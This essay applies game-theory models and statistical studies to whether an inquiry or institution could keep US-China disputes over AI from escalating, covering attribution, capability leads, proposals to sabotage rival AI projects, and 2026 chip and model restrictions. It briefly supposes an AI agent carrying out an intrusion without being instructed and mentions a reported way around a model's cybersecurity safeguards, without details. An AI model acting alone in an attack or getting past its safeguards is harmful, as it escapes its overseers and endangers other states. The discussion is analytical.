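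An attacker can also pretend to be a state that is more likely to be suspected. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures. In the model, states are more attractive to imitate if they are aggressive or if their own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence that points to a state can therefore be less convincing when that state is known for hacking. Baliga and colleagues think this partly explains why the United States has been slow to retaliate for attacks that seem to come from China.

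### When better attribution backfires

Baliga and colleagues found that a defender who gets better at identifying attackers may or may not suffer fewer attacks, depending on the kind of improvement. In one of their examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and the threshold is 0.75. In each round, there is an equal chance that Israel, Saudi Arabia, or neither has an opportunity to attack.

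At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly reads the rest as probably Israeli. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, wrongly reads another third as probably Israeli, and correctly identifies the rest. Israel attacks 80% of the time when it has the chance, and Saudi Arabia 50%. When the evidence points to Israel, Israel is guilty with probability 16/21, or about 0.76, so Iran retaliates.

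Then Iran learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. Attacks that look Saudi are no longer good evidence against Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating for them. With less to fear, Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of these additional attacks look Israeli, which weakens the evidence against Israel too. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

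Before the change, attacks occur in 43% of rounds and retaliation in 29%, and about a fifth of the retaliation hits Israel for something Saudi Arabia did. Afterwards, attacks occur in 67% of rounds and retaliation in none. Counting only retaliatory strikes would make this look like successful restraint, even though attacks are more frequent.

Deterrence can also weaken when the defender looks for too much certainty. In another of the paper's examples, the United States retaliates for some attacks from North Korean servers, even though each one might be a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which investigators sometimes find after an attack. When they don't find it, they become less confident that North Korea was responsible. North Korea is then more likely to get away with those attacks, and it attacks 33% of the time instead of 25%. The same might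 happen with AI incidents if governments came to expect a developer's logs to show who had instructed an agent. An attacker running a model on its own servers could point to the missing logs as a reason for doubt.

Some improvements always help in the model:

- detecting more attacks when the defender can also identify the attacker
- reducing false alarms
- detecting more attacks of every kind without making identification any worse

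Missing an attack is also better for deterrence than detecting it and suspecting the wrong state. These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is. Secret improvements to that information can only help the defender. But a standing international inquiry could hardly be secret, so the possible harms of better information would apply to it.

A defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance. The best policy is to retaliate more often after strong evidence than it would without a commitment, and possibly less often after weak evidence. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is middling or strong. With a commitment, it never retaliates after middling evidence and retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence. An agreement to act only on an inquiry's finding might serve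 as such a commitment, if governments kept to it when they were angry.

The model covers how often states attack but not what happens after retaliation, so states that suffer retaliation do not strike back in it. In a fuller model, a wrongly accused state might retaliate against the original victim, and the fighting could spread. Baliga and colleagues suggest that doubt could also stop this, because the wrongly accused state might not know who had struck it.

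In at least one case, misplaced blame came close to causing a confrontation. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, the US Department of Defense found that someone was taking data from military computers. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

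### Why a victim may stay silent

A victim can be certain who attacked it and still say nothing. Edwards and colleagues developed a model called the blame game to explain this. In the model, an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame it. "Blame" can include a counterattack as well as a public accusation. Some attackers are vulnerable, meaning blame would hurt them. Others are not, perhaps because the victim has no suitable way to respond.

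A victim that blames a vulnerable attacker gains g. If it blames an attacker it cannot hurt, it pays a cost C, for example by looking weak or by provoking another attack. Silence also has a cost, n, such as criticism at home. A victim that does not know whether its attacker is vulnerable should blame it when the probability v of vulnerability satisfies

v > (C − n)/(g + C).

In this formula, v is the chance that blame would hurt the attacker, which can be low even when the attacker's guilt is certain. If g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the victim should blame the attacker when v is above 0.5. If public outrage raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 0.2.

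A victim that knows its attacker is vulnerable always blames the attacker. If it knows that the attacker is not vulnerable, it stays silent when blame would leave it worse off than silence. Edwards and colleagues argue that this is why Syria did not blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility it was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it could not respond effectively, and an accusation would have drawn attention to that. Public pressure can instead push a victim to assign blame. In 2016 the US government blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would affect Russian behaviour.

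In their model, Edwards and colleagues assumed that staying silent hurts a victim more when it knows its attacker's position, because the public finds inaction harder to excuse. Better attribution can therefore make restraint more harmful to the victim without making the attacker any easier to hurt. They concluded that a victim seldom benefits from improving its own attribution. They also thought that peace might be more stable if both sides could attribute attacks well, because a state that expects to be a helpless victim may decide to attack first.

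### What a trusted finding would change

Doubt about blame can restrain a victim, encourage attackers or lead to a strike on the wrong state, and a finding that both governments trusted would affect all three. In the AI example, one victim holds back because it thinks there is a 50% chance that the suspect gave an order. The other thinks the chance is 80% and is ready to strike. An inquiry then reports whether the suspect gave the order. Both victims know how reliable the inquiry is, and in the table their initial probabilities are assumed to be correct.

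| Inquiry | Victim starts at 50%: chance it retaliates | Of which against a state that gave no order | Victim starts at 80%: chance it retaliates | Of which against a state that gave no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Right 60% of the time | 0% | 0% | 56% | 8% |
| Right 90% of the time | 50% | 5% | 74% | 2% |
| Always right | 50% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

As in the bargaining example, the inquiry restrains the side that was about to act and can embolden the cautious one. It also makes a victim that was about to strike much less likely to hit the wrong state. An inquiry would have to be right more than 75% of the time to provoke the cautious victim, but one that was right 58% of the time would sometimes restrain the one about to strike. A mediocre inquiry may therefore reduce retaliation more than a good one, though partly by clearing guilty states.

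The effect of an inquiry also depends on what it investigates. A report that the suspect's AI system carried out the intrusion would not move the cautious victim past its threshold, because it would leave the probability that the suspect ordered the intrusion at 0.57. The same report might restrain a victim that had never considered an AI system acting alone, if it included evidence that the system could have done so. A finding that the system had acted on instructions would make retaliation much more likely, but this is the hardest finding to make because the suspect holds the instructions.

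The blame game suggests another way a finding could increase retaliation. A victim that privately suspects a rival can let the matter drop. After a public finding of guilt, silence looks weaker, and blaming the rival is easier because the victim does not have to reveal its own sources. Both changes make the victim more likely to act, even against a rival it cannot hurt. Giving the finding to the two governments in confidence might avoid this, although it would do less to deter future attackers who care about their reputation.

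Neither government is likely to trust a finding of guilt unless the accused state can answer the evidence. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes sealed submissions to protect intelligence sources, and says any workable standard should exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. That rule would protect innocent states, but it might also exclude an intercepted instruction that could prove a state gave the order.

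A trusted inquiry could also deter attacks by making attackers more likely to be caught. In the blame game, this deters a vulnerable attacker if the harm from blame is greater than the gain from attacking, but has no effect on an attacker that blame cannot hurt. There might therefore be more retaliation per incident but fewer incidents, and neither model shows which effect would be larger in practice.

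The number of incidents could matter a great deal with AI. Lohn warns that a large enough increase in attacks would raise the overall risk of escalation even if each attack became less likely to cause it. If ten independent attacks each have a 1% chance of causing a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With a hundred such attacks at 0.5% each, it is about 39%.

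## Why a capability lead is a different kind of dispute

An inquiry can report something useful when states are unsure who was behind an intrusion. But when one government expects a rival to have much stronger AI soon, the two may agree on every fact and still end up fighting. Fearon explains war by private information and by commitment problems, and the second explanation applies here because nothing would hold the rival to its promises once it was stronger.

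### A deal that would not last

Suppose states A and B are dividing one prize today and another tomorrow, each worth 1. A war today would decide who gets both. A would win with probability 0.7 and lose 0.2 in value from the fighting, so war today is worth (0.7 × 2) − 0.2 = 1.2 to A. But B is developing AI that will make it much stronger. If they fight tomorrow instead, A will win with probability 0.2 and lose 0.1 in value from the fighting, so war will be worth only (0.2 × 1) − 0.1 = 0.1 to A. B knows this, so tomorrow it will offer A no more than 0.1.

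B can give up at most all of today's prize, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A, and A attacks. Expecting a bad settlement tomorrow is enough to make A attack, even if it doesn't believe that B would ever attack it.

If B also loses 0.2 by fighting, this war leaves B with 0.4. Both would do better if B gave up today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's, which would leave A with 1.3 and B with 0.7. But A knows today that once tomorrow comes, B will need to give up only 0.1 of that prize.

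An inquiry would only report what both governments already know. A limit on B's AI that A could verify might help. If the limit kept A's chance of winning tomorrow at 0.5, war tomorrow would be worth 0.4 to A, and peace could be worth up to 1.4 to A. B would also gain, because it could avoid war by giving A 0.8 of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's. B would keep 0.8 in total, twice what war would leave it. A rising state may therefore have good reason to accept a limit on itself, provided it believes its rival would otherwise attack.

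The limit doesn't have to freeze the balance of power, since peace is possible in this example as long as A's chance of winning tomorrow stays above 0.3. How long the change lasts also matters. If A and B are evenly matched today, a fall in A's chance from 0.5 to 0.2 does not cause a war, because today's prize is enough to compensate A. But if "tomorrow" stands for a long period whose prize is worth 3, war today is worth 1.8 to A and peace at most 1.5, so A attacks.

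In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the danger of an all-out AI race on the expectation of a large and lasting lead. The race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Generous and colleagues warn that a lead of several months could provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. No state has yet had such a lead, so these are forecasts. In the example, though, A acts on what it expects, so its leaders' belief in a forecast is enough to start the war.

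### Leads that governments misjudge

The example also assumes that A knows how strong B will be, which a real government would have to estimate. Spies and satellites can help it count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, cites R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. R1 required far less infrastructure than the leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

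A government can also overestimate a rival. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and concluding that China is about to pull ahead. A state that fears sabotage has an incentive to understate its progress, which gives its rival a reason to discount reassuring evidence.

American experts already disagree about China's aims. Chinese companies say they focus on practical uses of AI rather than AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community find this hard to believe and wonder whether it is a "fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, also doubts China is uninterested in AGI, but thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power.

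Suppose A thinks B will surge ahead with probability p. A's chance of winning tomorrow is 0.2 if B does and 0.5 if it doesn't. If B gives up today's prize in either case, peace is worth 1.4 − 0.3p to A, so A attacks when p is above two thirds. A therefore attacks at p = 0.8, and a perfectly reliable inquiry would prevent war in the one case in five where B was not going to surge ahead. At p = 0.5, A would have waited, but the same inquiry would lead it to attack half the time, when the report confirmed that B was about to surge ahead.

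Fact-finding can therefore ease alarm about a lead that doesn't exist, but it worsens alarm about a real one unless the finding comes with some way to limit B.

### The case for threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to live with this danger. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they expect that if any state tried to dominate the others by building it alone, rivals would sabotage the project first. A government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought devastating retaliation. Unlike nuclear powers, these states would threaten to act before a rival's project succeeded.

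The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The early steps would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss which projects they would attack and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Data centres would be in remote places, so that a strike would be less likely to kill civilians.

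In the two-period example, sabotage can replace war at a smaller loss to A. Suppose an operation lowers A's payoff by 0.05 and, if it works, keeps A's chance tomorrow at 0.5. A then prefers sabotage to war if sabotage works more than half the time. If B's retaliation would lower A's payoff by another 0.1, sabotage has to work more than five times in six. The plan therefore depends on how reliable sabotage is and how the victim responds, and critics have challenged it on both points.

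Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether a capability lead would be large enough to justify sabotage. They argue that AI may advance without a sudden jump, that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that a rival could steal the leader's model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that six months could become a decisive gap if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up enormously. They call this an intelligence recursion, and it is their main example of a red line, an activity that would justify sabotage.

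Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a line can work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state can keep advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, adds that a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, so it would be hard to forbid one without restricting the other. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also argues that the proposed line comes dangerously late, because a rival that crosses it may be close to a decisive advantage.

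Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison seems weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI could gradually take over a company's research without outsiders noticing. More practically, they suggest that governments could keep discussing which developments worry them and refine the line over time. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a rival to react. MIRI and Arnold both think it could happen too quickly for that.

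MIRI argues that the plan's use of threats to obtain inspections is circular. A state has to see that its rival has crossed a line before it can carry out the threat, but it may not be able to see that without the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would rely on espionage at first and add inspections later. They also argue that the risk of attacking on bad intelligence comes from the race itself and would exist without their plan. That is a fair point, but a policy that encourages governments to act on uncertain estimates could still lead to more attacks on harmless projects.

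Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even a credible threat might not deter, because a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is much the same as what it would lose to sabotage. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and trying to build it costs 5. The government is better off not trying only if sabotage would succeed more than 95% of the time. If a successful attack also did 50 worth of wider damage, the threshold would fall to about 63%. This is why MIRI thinks the threat would have to extend beyond AI projects, which would make it more potent and much more dangerous.

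A success rate of 95% looks out of reach. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved copy of a model. They could also spread the work over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. In their view, threats would only need to slow a rival down and steer it away from the riskiest methods. In the two-period example, a delay can prevent a war if it keeps A's chance tomorrow above 0.3.

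The victim of sabotage might also retaliate, possibly against the wrong state. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their plan depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a state whether or not anyone could prove who did it. But the victim would still have lost its project without knowing which of several states was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to feel threatened by the states that lead in AI. If Russia sabotaged an American data centre, Washington might blame China.

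Other researchers want to make the lead less frightening instead. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the United States can withstand the arrival of AGI without disrupting its own progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If resilience raised A's chance tomorrow from 0.2 to above 0.3, A would do better to wait, even without B's agreement.

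### What inspectors would have to measure

Inspectors could verify a limit without measuring exactly what B's AI can do. They would only have to show that B cannot become strong enough to push A's chance below 0.3. A rough measure might be enough, if it tracked whatever makes B strong.

Chips are the most promising thing to measure, because they are physical objects and advanced AI needs many of them. Hendrycks and Khoja list AI-assisted inspections of data centres and devices that confirm where chips are, and describe research on implementing such measures as early but promising. Arnold objects that the AI tools for this do not exist yet and may arrive too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, still treats as open questions how much computing power the most worrying abilities require and how states could detect violations of an agreement. Researchers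 therefore know what they might inspect, but they have not shown that one rival could rely on the results to constrain another.

Inspectors who counted only the chips that China had imported legally or made itself would miss almost two fifths of its advanced computing power at the end of 2027, if a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is right. The institute expected China to get nearly a third of that power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reported these estimates, which predate the new US rule on rented chips.

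Even an accurate count would not be enough to determine how capable a model is. MIRI notes that developers can extend a model's abilities well after its main training, through further training and software that lets it act as an agent, and that they cannot fully predict the results. It would therefore set the limit much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor either more easily, but such a limit would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

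Closer inspection would reveal more about a model but also expose secrets that a rival could use. Ding's study of American cooperation with other states on nuclear safety, as described by Hatz, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An inspector who can examine an AI company's training methods may learn how to copy them. Copying would reduce the lead, which might make war less likely, but the risk of it would give the leading state a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

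A limit also has to apply to the state that is pulling ahead. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. They conclude that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. If the United States is ahead in AI and moving faster, a limit that reassured China would have to restrain American companies. It would also need a way to settle disputes over compliance, which one draft treaty on AI includes.

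### How states have reacted so far

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The announcement showed China how far ahead an American company was. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

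A visible lead was not enough to cause escalation in this case. The reaction to Mythos did not reach even a protest, the first rung of the ladder. One possible reason is that the Chinese government did not see Mythos as a step towards lasting American dominance. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security advisor, said that Chinese officials take the idea of AGI less seriously than Americans do. Alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss reviving plans for an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May, but the willingness to talk was limited. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said that US policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a race that only one side could win.

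On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the United States government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the country or worked for Anthropic, from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Until then, American export controls had covered the chips and tools behind AI. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

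Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw and did not think the flaw justified withdrawing the model. The order could count as the third rung, an unfriendly but lawful act, because it denied other countries a valuable technology. But it applied to allies as much as to rivals, and the apparent reason was a fault in an American product. The order is therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can restrict a model than of how a dispute between states escalates.

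The clearest case came on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports of the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need licences,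 with some exceptions.

The rule resembles a verified limit in that it caps computing power and makes suppliers check who is using it. But Washington imposed it alone, and only on states other than the leader. From Beijing's point of view, it widens the expected gap, while the limit in the two-period example narrows it.

China's Commerce Ministry protested the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also called for "consultation and cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The American rule was on the third rung and China's protest was on the first, though the countermeasures it threatened would be higher. Its most obvious option was to restrict exports of critical minerals. Under a tacit bargain between the two governments, China kept exporting the minerals and the United States held off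 on new technology restrictions. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire later in November.

Three days after the rule came out, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described unusual warmth between them and quoted one economist who thought Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. By then China had threatened to retaliate but had not. Its restraint fits the two-period example if China expected to catch up or thought Trump would soften the rule. China could equally have been protecting the trade truce, which ran until 10 January 2027.

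The two countries did share one relevant institution, a Board of Trade set up after the May summit. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States issued the chip rule three days later.

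## Statistical studies of organisations, militarised disputes and cyber incidents

The Board of Trade had met only once before the United States issued its chip rule, so it provides little evidence about whether shared institutions restrain governments. Political scientists have much larger samples of older disputes, and since the 1990s they have compared thousands of pairs of states to test whether those that share more memberships in international organisations threaten or fight each other less often.

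### Shared memberships and the start of disputes

*The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) tests Immanuel Kant's 1795 argument that representative government, trade and international law could together support a lasting peace. Each of its 19,752 observations covers one pair of states in one year between 1950 and 1985. The study includes only pairs that shared a border or contained a major power, because most other pairs had little opportunity to fight.

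For each pair of states, the researchers counted the intergovernmental organisations that both belonged to and checked whether the two had a militarised dispute the following year. The average pair shared 33 organisations. The United States and the People's Republic of China shared none before 1971. The model also accounted for democracy, trade, economic growth, relative power, alliances and borders.

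Two bordering states that were average in other respects had a 9.3% chance of a dispute in any year. The chance was 7.2%, or 23% lower, if the number of organisations they shared was one standard deviation (a common measure of how much pairs differ) above average. It was 6.1% if both states were fully democratic, and 13.9% if one was fully democratic and the other fully autocratic. This difference in political system raised the risk by more than the extra memberships lowered it.

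Russett and colleagues gave every organisation the same weight, and more than half of the organisations in that era had economic functions. They describe several ways membership might keep the peace, including mediation, better information and a growing sense of common identity, but a single count cannot distinguish between them. They also excluded purely bilateral bodies, so an arrangement like the Board of Trade would not be counted.

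States that already get on may join more organisations together. Russett and colleagues counted memberships a year before the disputes to reduce this problem, but good relations often last much longer than a year. They also tested the reverse effect and found that a pair with a dispute shared about two fewer organisations the next year than an otherwise similar pair. They think that peace and membership reinforce each other. When they tried to estimate both effects at once, three methods gave contradictory answers, so it is unclear how much of the 23% is due to the organisations.

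Later studies cast doubt on the idea that sharing more organisations makes disputes less likely. In *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010) extended the study period to 2000 and found no significant link between the number of shared organisations and the outbreak of disputes. They note that Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom had reported in 2004 that only the most structured organisations and those concerned with security made disputes less likely.

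Other studies look at the wider network, in which two states with few direct ties may still work with the same partners. According to *IGO membership, network convergence, and credible signaling in militarized disputes* (2013), states that increasingly worked with each other's partners started fewer disputes. The proposed explanation is that building these ties requires sacrifices that a state planning to exploit the others is unlikely to make. *The networked peace*, an article in the Journal of Peace Research, groups organisations into clusters whose members have many direct and indirect links. Once the analysis included membership of the same clusters, the number of shared organisations no longer had a detectable effect.

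If these results apply to the United States and China, a new incident channel would do little to change their general relationship, because it would add one tie without changing their other partners. It could still help in a particular crisis, but none of these studies measured that.

### Shorter disputes, and a doubtful test of why

Shannon and colleagues mainly studied how long disputes last. Across 1,669 disputes between two states, they compared pairs with many shared organisations to pairs with few. When the number of shared organisations rose from 17 to 36, a range that covers the middle half of pairs, the share of disputes still going after 100 days fell by about 5 percentage points. When the number rose from 0 to 107, the highest in the data, the share fell by 29 points. They found the same pattern in disputes that caused deaths in battle.

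They illustrate the effect with the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. El Salvador invaded on 14 July. Four days later, a committee of the Organization of American States recommended a ceasefire and told El Salvador to withdraw within 72 hours. El Salvador did not withdraw, and in some places its troops kept advancing. On 29 July the organisation's foreign ministers received a draft resolution that would have named El Salvador as the aggressor and imposed sanctions on its coffee exports. El Salvador began to withdraw in early August. The recommendation alone had not been enough, so the case is better evidence for the effect of institutions that can threaten penalties than of those that can only advise.

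Shannon and colleagues also examined which kinds of organisation shorten disputes. One of their measures counted shared organisations that can intervene in members' disputes and help to enforce agreements, such as the African Union. Another counted shared security bodies that are highly organised and learn a lot about their members' forces. Pairs of states that shared more of the enforcing organisations had shorter disputes, but not fewer. Sharing more of the security bodies was associated with fewer disputes, but had no clear association with how long they lasted.

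This finding does not show whether an AI incident body that only supplies information would prevent disputes, because the test does not separate informing from enforcing. The only informing bodies listed are the European Union, NATO, the United Nations, the Warsaw Pact and the Western European Union, and all five are on the enforcing list too. Apart from the United Nations, these are also unions or alliances of states that were already on the same side, which might explain why their members had fewer disputes. The United Nations is the only one of the five to which both the United States and China belong.

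Shannon and colleagues doubt that most organisations have much information to offer in a crisis. An organisation, like the mediators in Fey and Ramsay's model, usually knows only what its members choose to reveal. An AI incident body with its own investigators might do better, but these data include no such body.

A short war can be very destructive, so a shorter dispute is not necessarily a milder one. Shannon and colleagues raise the possibility that leaders may be readier to start fighting if they expect an organisation to step in when they start losing, because this makes fighting less risky for them. Their data do not show whether this happens.

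### When the choice of cases misleads

Selection effects can make a useless institution look effective. Suppose friendly pairs of states have disputes in 2% of years and hostile pairs in 20%, whether or not they belong to an organisation. If 80 of 100 friendly pairs belong, but only 20 of 100 hostile pairs do, members will have disputes in 5.6% of years and non-members in 16.4%. Anyone who compared the two groups would conclude that the organisation prevents about two thirds of disputes.

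Once a crisis has begun, the bias can run the other way and make a helpful organisation look harmful. Suppose mild crises escalate 20% of the time and grave ones 80% without an organisation's involvement, which always lowers the chance by ten percentage points. If the organisation enters 10 of 100 mild crises and 90 of 100 grave ones, 64% of the crises it enters will escalate, compared with 26% of those it doesn't.

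Researchers can correct for this fairly easily if they can measure how serious each crisis was. A leader's determination is much harder to measure. Researchers can allow for such hidden causes by estimating two outcomes together, such as whether a dispute starts and how long it lasts, and checking whether the unexplained parts are related. Shannon and colleagues found that the hidden causes that made disputes more likely also made them shorter. They suspect that some states start disputes as a bluff and back down when fighting seems close.

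### An organisation's opposition and the escalation of crises

Chiba and Fang (2014), in *Institutional Opposition, Regime Accountability, and International Conflict*, came closest to testing the claim about escalation, because they studied what states did after a military threat. Their data on territorial disputes from 1946 to 1995 include 242 monthly observations in which a challenger, the state that wants to change who holds a territory, made a military threat. In 177 of them (73%), the challenger went on to a high level of escalation, meaning it built up its forces further or used large-scale force. In the other 65, it did little more than make the threat.

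Chiba and Fang then searched two records of world events, one yearly and one monthly, to see whether an international organisation had opposed the challenger. Organisations were involved in 95 of the 242 observations and supported the challenger in five. Chiba and Fang counted the other 90 as opposition, although in most of them the organisation had asked both sides to stop fighting. They also counted sending a mediator who did not take the challenger's side as opposition. More than 60% of the 95 involved the UN Security Council or General Assembly, and a few involved a court. Their measure therefore mostly covers organisations taking a position and calling for restraint, with little fact-finding or adjudication.

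Chiba and Fang expected this opposition to work through the challenger's public. When an organisation debates a crisis, people at home may learn that other countries oppose their government's policy, that it is likely to fail, or that their leader's real aims differ from the stated ones. A leader has more reason to care what the public learns if people can get this information and remove leaders who pursue bad policies. They call this accountability and measure it on a scale from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic.

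The Suez Crisis of 1956 shows how this might happen. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France went to the UN Security Council, largely to provide cover for military action. They later vetoed a Council resolution against them, but the matter moved to the General Assembly, which demanded a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5 on 2 November. Crowds demonstrated in London, and the opposition Labour Party asked in Parliament whether the government would comply. Britain announced a ceasefire on 6 November. The US government had also helped to start a run on the pound, so it is hard to say how much the vote and the protests achieved.

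In the statistical results, opposition made a difference only when the challenger was accountable. The table gives the estimated chance that a highly democratic challenger will escalate to a high level after making a threat.

| Method | Organisation opposed the challenger | No organisation opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected for selection | 76% | 94% |
| Not corrected | 99% | 93% |

Chiba and Fang put the corrected reduction at 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 31), although the two figures are 18 points apart. They found no detectable difference for a typical autocratic challenger. Without opposition, democratic challengers escalated about as often as autocratic ones.

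The conclusion depends heavily on the correction, which reverses the answer. The correction assumes that organisations tend to oppose challengers who were already likely to escalate, for reasons the data do not record. The estimated correlation of 0.58 between the hidden causes of opposition and those of escalation is a strong sign of this. The assumption also fits what people inside the United Nations have said. U Thant, a former Secretary-General, wrote that governments usually bring the UN great problems when they can think of nothing else to do.

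To separate the two processes, the model uses a variable that should make an organisation more likely to intervene without otherwise affecting escalation. Chiba and Fang chose the number of security organisations that the challenger belongs to. This is an imperfect choice because it predicts opposition only weakly, and because other researchers, including Shannon and colleagues, argue that memberships change how states behave in disputes even when no organisation intervenes. Chiba and Fang got similar results when they allowed for a direct effect of memberships and when they left memberships out. But in those versions, the correction relies more on an assumption about how the hidden causes are distributed, which nobody can check directly. The finding is a good reason to think that opposition can restrain some governments, but it is too imprecise to predict by how much.

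Chiba and Fang also considered whether pressure from the United States or sanctions might explain the effect. The United States tried to dissuade the challenger in 17 of the 90 cases of opposition, and 16 of those escalated to the high level. Sanctions, threats of sanctions or similar measures accompanied opposition in eight cases, and all eight escalated. They conclude that coercion did not cause the restraint they found. That seems likely, but these raw counts may suffer from the selection problem that the main model corrects, since outside powers might also save their strongest measures for the worst crises.

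In the corrected estimate, about three quarters of democratic challengers would still escalate despite opposition. This estimate is for a particularly dangerous hypothetical case, in which the challenger is militarily stronger and the territory has both strategic and economic value. Chiba and Fang report similar results for other cases.

### What this implies for the United States and China

Chiba and Fang do not give scores for either country, but by their definition the American government is more accountable than the Chinese government. An organisation that opposed escalation by either government might therefore have some effect in Washington, but probably less in Beijing.

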